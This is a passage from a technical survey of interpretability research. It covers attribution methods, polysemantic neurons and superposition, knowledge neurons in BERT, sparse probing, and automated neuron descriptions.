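Bilodeau and colleagues also identify questions that can still be answered. If the model is known to be linear, the scores show how it responds. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient gives the answer. For larger changes, one can alter the input many times and run the model each time. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

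The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables of measurements and three of them images. They tested whether the scores could predict if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. They checked the predictions by changing each input by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

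The results for tabular data are more worrying than those for images, because people ask whether a higher income would help a loan application. The image experiment tested single pixels, and few people use an attribution map to ask about one pixel.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem is unsurprising because simple scores can't be expected to capture a highly complicated function. That seems unfair, since the peaked function has only two straight pieces. But the paper usefully proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions when several inputs are correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

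### Do attributions help people find spurious cues?

A spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations helped students notice that a classifier was relying on snow, but the snow was plainly visible in the pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when people don't know what to look for.

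The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a cue to one class. The cue was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. The figure was below 10% for normal networks trained for comparison.

An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the actual maps matched this ideal, using a standard index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. These are the results for IG on images that contained the tag:

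| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

IG highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but it highlighted the tag almost as much in the dog photographs when the network ignored it, so a user could easily raise a false alarm. Gradients and guided backpropagation had the same problem. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. If the user looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it.

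Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, so the study is only indirect evidence about integrated gradients.

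For classifiers that relied on a cue, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not they had received the warning. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes.

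These results suggest using attribution to check a specific suspicion rather than to search for unknown faults. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the scores on images that contain the suspected cue, for the class the cue is thought to indicate. The false alarms in the dog photographs are a reason to also remove the cue and see whether the answer changes.

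## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, 2020–2022

Most tools for interpreting language models no longer use single neurons as their basic unit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives several reasons, including that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs and that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. Researchers published much of the early evidence for both between 2020 and 2022, along with a theory of why training would produce such neurons.

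### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and wrote in *Zoom In* that they believed the typical neuron was understandable. One of their best examples was a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These neurons fired for curves in both photographs and artificial drawings. Their input weights showed how the network assembles a curve from shorter pieces, and later neurons used them to detect circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand to assemble curves in the same way, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is far more evidence than anyone had for the cat neuron of 2012.

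But InceptionV1 also has a neuron, 4e:55, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. They rejected the explanation that 4e:55 responds to something its inputs share, such as headlights looking a little like eyes. Their pictures from activation maximization showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a blend of the three.

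A neuron can respond to very different pictures without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and a later neuron that responds to both. The later neuron is not polysemantic in this respect, because the two orientations are views of the same thing. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on what the researcher considers related.

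Olah and colleagues wanted to explain the network by following the weights from neuron to neuron, but polysemantic neurons make this harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron could mean that either cats or cars are evidence for what the later neuron detects.

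Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show where such neurons come from. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent, and the car detector instead feeds into several neurons that seem to be mainly for other things, especially dogs. The network could already tell cars from dogs, so the mixing wasn't a failure to separate them. They suggested that this mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

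This evidence comes from reading the weights in one circuit. The essay doesn't report how common such circuits are or test whether later layers recover "car" from the dog neurons. In 2026 Cammarata, one of its authors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence.

### A neuron for Spider-Man

A year after *Zoom In*, much the same group reported neurons that were more specific and more abstract than any they had seen before. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images from the internet with their captions. One neuron in CLIP's image processor fires for photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, for comic-book drawings of the character, and for images of the written word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects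 faces in photographs barely responds to drawings of faces or to text. Another CLIP neuron responds to the television series *Friends* and fires for Jennifer Aniston. Goh and colleagues called the CLIP neurons multimodal and compared them to neurons in the human brain that respond to particular people.

For some neurons, the researchers looked well beyond the few images that activated them most. They collected about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Of the images that raised its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with Trump. The neuron fired more weakly for people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, so it responds to many things, but they are related.

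Goh and colleagues also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic, and couldn't make sense of the other 6%. The sample was small, so the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%, but polysemantic neurons were clearly a minority in this layer.

Much of what CLIP can recognize has no neuron of its own. This includes the vast majority of people it recognizes, whom it represents with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Pence. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognize a photograph of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but its researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to be a simple combination of neurons for ideas like "California" and "city".

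Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to things that seem to be linked. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suggest that the network may have confused these words early in training because they look alike, then attached the images that go with each to the same neuron, though they hadn't ruled out coincidence. If they are right, some polysemantic neurons result from early confusion rather than from a need to save space.

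### Two features in one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training can produce superposition. A feature here is a concept-like quantity that a network represents, either in one neuron or in a direction spread over many. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. This is hard to check in a real network because nobody has a list of its features, so Elhage and colleagues made up the features themselves.

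The input to their network is a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n features into a smaller number of hidden values, h, and then recover them:

h = Wx,

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column Wᵢ of the weight matrix W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. Training makes the following error small, on average over many inputs:

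Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden value. The network can use W = (1, 0), which stores the first feature and ignores the second, or W = (1, −1), which makes the hidden value x₁ − x₂. In the second case, with no bias, the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Hidden value | Before the ReLU | Recovered features |
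|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The sign of the hidden value shows which feature is present. Reading the absent feature gives −1, and the ReLU turns this into the correct answer, 0. If both features are present they cancel, and the network can't distinguish this from neither being present. (The hidden value has no ReLU of its own here. An ordinary ReLU neuron couldn't output −1.)

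### Why sparsity matters

Whether the trick is worthwhile depends on how often the two features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and suppose both are equally important. If the network stores only the first feature, the best it can do for the second is always to guess its average value. The expected errors are

storing one feature: p/3 − p²/4,

storing both in superposition: p²/3.

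The error from superposition depends on p² because it arises only when both features are present.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error when storing one | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Superposition is four times worse if both features are always present, but about a hundred times better if each is present 1% of the time.

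Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks ignored the second feature, used the hidden value only for that feature, or stored both features in superposition. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

With five features and two hidden values, they saw the following as the features became sparser:

- When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest.
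- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, unlike in opposite pairs, an active feature produces false positive values when its neighbours are read. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature has the value 1, reading either neighbour gives about 0.31, which the ReLU lets through because it is positive. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The network learns a negative bias that reduces or removes these false readings, and it lengthens its vectors to make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature's reading.

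A layer with n neurons has only n directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for many more features. Many real features are also very sparse. Most positions in an image don't show a dog's head, and language models store information about people whose names probably come up less than once in a million tokens.

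Interference also makes a network easier to attack, which the average error doesn't measure. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker can disturb an important feature by making tiny changes to the many others that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much this explains adversarial examples in real networks.

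Elhage and colleagues were similarly cautious about their other results. The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the network's dimensions, but not that superposition is why neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. The researchers chose the number of features and their sparsity, which are both unknown in a real network.

### When features line up with neurons

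So far, nothing in these networks gives single neurons a special role. As with the residual stream, we can rotate the hidden layer without changing the network's output. Rotating by O replaces W with OW, but the output depends on W only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

A layer has a privileged basis if something in its design makes its individual values special, as the nonlinearity does for MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue that asking what a single neuron means only makes sense in a layer with a privileged basis.

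"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the effect of a privileged basis by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When the features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons still did, while the other two shared three features. When each feature was present only 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. So a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but neurons can still become polysemantic if the features are sparse enough. A network can also contain both readable and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 and CLIP do.

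In another test, a network had to use 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network handled more of them by sharing neurons, though with some error. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's weaker activations would have a mixture of causes, but its strongest would nearly all come from the main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the neuron had a single meaning.

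### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation for them. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, but a neuron can be polysemantic even when features don't outnumber dimensions.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, "cat" (c) and "car" (r), with these activations:

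A = c + r,

B = c + 2r.

Both neurons fire for cats and for cars, so both look polysemantic. But the network has stored the two features along directions that don't line up with its two neurons, and the next layer can recover them exactly, since r = B − A and c = 2A − B. If both are present, A is 2 and B is 3, which gives 1 for each feature. Exact recovery wasn't possible when two features shared one neuron.

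A neuron can also look polysemantic because it responds to something people have no name for. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons in InceptionV1 that detect fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Someone who saw only photographs that activated such a neuron might conclude that the photographs had nothing in common.

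The remedy depends on why the neurons respond to several unrelated things. For neurons A and B, finding two better directions is enough. If the layer is in superposition, researchers need to find more directions than there are neurons, which they try to do with sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

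### A neuron whose meaning changes with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a problem with the usual way of naming neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, which adds a special token to the start of every text, and represented each sentence by this token's final 768-entry vector. They treated each entry as a neuron and looked at the sentences that activated it most.

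Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of the three datasets they describe:

| Dataset | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test | Historical events, starting with a date |
| Novels | Characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat |

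Someone with only one of these datasets could easily have given neuron 221 a confident and misleading name.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction, and some were chosen at random. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

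| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten at random | 14% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be near each other and have something in common, even if the direction itself means nothing. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

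Some directions were consistently related to the text. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any one dataset, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four.

The comparison with random directions provides little evidence about neurons in the narrower sense, because the 768 entries come from the output of BERT's last layer rather than the middle of an MLP. No nonlinearity acts on them separately, so they have no privileged basis, and there was no reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. Goh and colleagues found that neurons in CLIP, which do have a privileged basis, were easier to interpret than random directions. The effect of the dataset is a more general problem, because it could arise for any unit named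 on the basis of its top examples.

### What top examples can support

A label based on a neuron's top examples describes those examples, but only further tests can show that it also describes the neuron. Finding a pattern is weak evidence by itself, because random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did. The rate for neurons was 80%, compared with 14% for random sentences.

One way to test a neuron's label is to check it on other kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. The 2017 sentiment neuron does well on this test because it also tracked sentiment in film reviews, though its model was trained on product reviews.

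Another is to look at weaker activations, which are much more common than strong ones. Goh and colleagues did this for a CLIP neuron that responds to East Africa, labelling more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations seemed to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people in the picture. The label "East African flags and names" would fit the neuron's top images but miss most of the cases in which it fires.

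## Finding transformer neurons that store facts, 2018–2024

Researchers who wanted to name a neuron usually started with the neuron and looked for text or images that made it fire. Attribution lets them start with an output and find the neurons that contributed to it.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden neurons. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, the neurons' activations change too. A neuron's conductance is the part of the total change in output that passes through that neuron:

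conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα.

Here dy/dα is how fast the neuron's activation y changes along the line, and ∂F/∂y is how fast the output changes with y. The formula comes from applying the chain rule to the IG scores, so it can also show how much of each input's score passes through each neuron.

In the two-word network, the neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline (no words) to the input ("not good"). The output falls by 2 for each unit of activation, so the neuron's conductance is −2. "Good" also contributes +1 directly.

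| Route | From "good" | From "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Through the neuron | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Both (the IG score) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The bottom row is the same for the network that computes −n, which ignores "good". But that network has no neuron, and its only contribution is −1 from "not" by the direct route. Conductance therefore distinguishes two networks that have the same IG scores for this phrase.

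The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in output, as long as we also count any route that bypasses the layer. Simpler scores, such as activation and internal influence, don't have this property. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so it can't show that the neuron lowered the output. Internal influence averages ∂F/∂y along the line but ignores how y changed, so it can have the wrong sign.

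Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these scores with ablation in an image classifier and a network that judged the sentiment of reviews. They used 100 inputs for each and scored whole channels. These are the correlations between each score and the change in output when they removed one channel at a time:

| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
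| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation times gradient did best, and it also takes much less computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test is biased towards it, because removing one channel while keeping the rest fixed is much like measuring a gradient. Conductance did better on a different test, in which they used each score to choose a few channels, then trained a simple classifier on those channels to distinguish five kinds of image. With five channels, average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient, but with 20 channels the gap was about three points.

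In the image network, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484, changed the predicted label. In the sentiment network, three channels had high conductance for the words "not good". They also had high conductance in other sentences with negation or faint praise, such as "if not memorable, are at least interesting", though there were some stray errors. The researchers used attribution to find the channels, then used other sentences to work out what those channels did.

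Conductance was slow to compute at first. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed that it is equivalent to applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer, along the path its activations take, and gave a faster implementation. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) used this version on a transformer that ranks search results.

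### MLP layers as memories

Conductance finds neurons that matter for an output but does not explain why a transformer would store a fact in one. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP layers work like key-value memories. A key-value memory compares a query with many keys and returns a weighted mixture of the values attached to the keys that match. An MLP layer does almost the same calculation. A neuron's input vector is the key, its output vector is the value, and its activation measures how well the key matches the residual stream. The main difference is that the activations, unlike the weights in the mixture, don't have to add up to 1.

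To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning, such as television programmes. However, the study didn't compare the neurons with random directions. In BERT, people found patterns for random directions just as often as for neurons.

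The values are easier to test, because multiplying an output vector by the model's final weight matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues checked whether a neuron's top-scoring word was the next word in the text that activated it most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, though a random guess would be right just 0.0004% of the time. In one rare case, a neuron in layer 15 promotes "part" and fires on phrases such as "owing in large", and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 examples that activated it most.

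A second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), examined the top 30 words for each output vector, this time with random vectors for comparison. In the Wikipedia model, people could assign 55.1% of the top words to some concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", as well as "burgers" and "sushi".

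Geva and colleagues then used output vectors to steer GPT-2. They chose ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce offensive text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Choosing the neurons by hand took less than five minutes. When they used an automatic toxicity score to choose the neurons instead, the share fell only to 52.7%.

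Neither study suggests that a prediction normally comes from one neuron. In the Wikipedia model, hundreds of neurons in each layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer promoted most was not the top word of any of its neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, combined the memory view with integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind particular facts. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons. BERT can fill in a missing word, so they tested a fact with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The search has four steps:

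1. Write several prompts that express the same fact in different words. They had about nine for each kind of fact.
2. For each prompt, score every neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer, as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Keep only those that pass step 3 for most of the prompts. The threshold starts at 70% of prompts and moves up or down until an average of two to five neurons per fact remain.

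The fourth step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt and not to the fact. The score in the second step is

score = a × ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂a at activation αa) dα,

where a is the neuron's actual activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 points.

This differs from conductance because the prompt stays the same and only one neuron changes. By the same argument that proves additivity, the integral equals P with the neuron at its actual value minus P with the neuron at zero. So the score, as the formula defines it, is the effect of ablating that one neuron. The search took about 13 seconds per fact, too little time to vary 36,864 neurons one by one, so the program presumably varied many together and its scores only approximate the ablation effect. Scores defined by the formula don't generally add up to the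 total, because the effect of one neuron can depend on the others.

The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the last layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by activation alone, using the same filtering.

| Change to the neurons | Neurons found by attribution | Neurons found by activation |
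|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | probability of correct answer falls by 29.03% | falls by 1.47% |
| Activation doubled | rises by 31.17% | falls by 1.27% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% could mean a drop from 40% to about 28%. The first row is weak evidence for the method, because the search had selected neurons whose ablation lowers the probability. The second row is a better test, since doubling takes the neurons outside the range the search covered.

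Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web, after hiding the answer. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 when it contained only the first. The neurons for Ireland's capital fired strongly on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but much more weakly on one calling it an iconic destination. This suggests the neurons respond to the relation "capital of" and not only to the two names.

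Finally, they tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. When they edited about four neurons per fact, BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. The method therefore finds neurons where an edit can work, although about two in three edits failed.

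In another test, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero to erase a whole kind of fact. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the right word. Doing this for people's occupations raised perplexity by 128% on those facts and by 4% on others.

### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search to look for grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the second neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including some the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same layers.

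The plural neuron doesn't follow the rule of grammar exactly. Setting it to zero also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together. Zeroing the number neurons changed probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by other researchers in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

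Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a 2022 editing method that changes the weights of an MLP layer and almost always gets the model to give the intended answer. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in a large version of GPT-2, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

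Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". The failed edits show that changing one association doesn't change everything a person would infer from it. But a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate associations, in which case we would expect editing one to leave the other unchanged. Finding grammar neurons shows that the search finds neurons with a strong influence on a chosen word, whether a fact or a rule of grammar determines that word. It doesn't show that the factual neurons are spurious.

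A few neurons can noticeably raise or lower the probability of a particular answer, and some of them respond to a recognizable pattern. This doesn't show that the fact is located in those neurons, because a neuron can also influence an answer by controlling whether information from elsewhere gets through.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues for the second explanation. It repeated the attribution search on 20 prompts in one layer and found many of the same neurons for unrelated answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, whereas removing stored facts should have lowered it. The paper concludes that these neurons promote common function words and that the fact arrives through attention.

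The neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT rarely overlapped between different kinds of fact, and ablating them did lower the probability, so this result doesn't directly refute theirs. It is also puzzling, because ablating a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability if that neuron is ablated alone. Either the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons have a different effect when removed together. Still, the result shows that attribution scores alone can't establish where a model stores a fact.

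Researchers kept using the search method after the debate about facts died down. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses integrated gradients to look for neurons involved in distinguishing true statements from false ones. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' method to find neurons related to social bias and then strengthens them.

### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons by the information they carry. They trained classifiers that could use at most k neurons to detect a property of the text. If a classifier with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to decode the property. For small k, they could prove that their chosen set was the best from a shortlist of promising neurons. This partly avoids the earlier problem of judging a ranking of neurons by the same classifier that produced it. They tested over 100 properties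 in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

Some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a property of a whole passage. One fired on French text, another on US patents and another on code in Go. The Go neuron fired on the word "return" only when the surrounding code was in Go. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the French neuron from the smallest model, the prediction error rose by 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the error by only 0.2%.

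Neurons that responded to a two-word phrase, by contrast, also fired on many unrelated phrases. In an early layer of one model, three neurons each responded more to "social security" than to either word in another phrase, but each fired even more strongly on some unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because each neuron fired on a different set of unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

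Such phrases suit superposition. In the toy networks, storing two features in one dimension caused errors only when both were present. A token can't end both "social security" and "prime factors", so their features can share a dimension without causing this error.

However, a classifier can need several neurons even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for athletes in different sports, so a classifier for "athlete" needs several neurons to cover the different sports. Most of these neurons responded to anything about their sport, but the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to text about Canada.

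The choice of text can make a probe's results misleading, as it can when someone reads a neuron's top examples. One neuron was excellent at distinguishing the titles of scientific papers from a random sample of other text. But titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it fired. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the sample to affect the score.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

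Sparse probing requires researchers to choose in advance which properties to look for. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, avoided this by looking for neurons that develop again when training starts from different random weights, much as Anthony Bau and colleagues had done with translation models. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 medium models that had been trained separately on the same data. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the correlation they got after replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, and then averaged the differences. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5.

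Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% for GPT-2 small and 1.26% for a model from another family. The cut-off is arbitrary, but the conditions were favourable because the copies differed only in their random starting point.

Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. They tended to be mostly off and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Some fired on a particular letter, one on tokens that follow a comma, and one in medical text. Others were easier to describe by their effect on the output, such as a neuron that makes every number between 1700 and 2050 less likely. None of these examples concerns a particular fact, such as a country's capital.

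A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next stage of training it examined, and that ablating them made predictions significantly worse. The other 99% of neurons may still represent the same concepts in every model. The test only matches single neurons, so it would miss a concept that one model stores in one neuron and another spreads over several.

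## Automatic neuron descriptions and learned features, 2023–2026

Describing neurons by hand is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert took six hours to describe 100 neurons from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, describing all 458,752 of the model's neurons would take about 14 years of full-time work. Many of the neurons also respond to several unrelated things.

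Since 2023, researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to have language models write the descriptions of neurons. The other is to replace the neurons with features that a second network learns, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning.

### One model describes another

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which has three steps for each neuron:

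1. GPT-4 receives the text excerpts that activated the neuron most, out of 50,000, along with the neuron's activation on each token. It writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
2. A second copy of GPT-4 receives only this description and some new excerpts. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

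Suppose the predictions for five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the actual activations are 0, 1, 9, 1 and 0. With pᵢ for the predictions, aᵢ for the actual values, and p̄ and ā for their averages, the correlation is

Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²) = 52 / √(48 × 58.8) ≈ 0.98.

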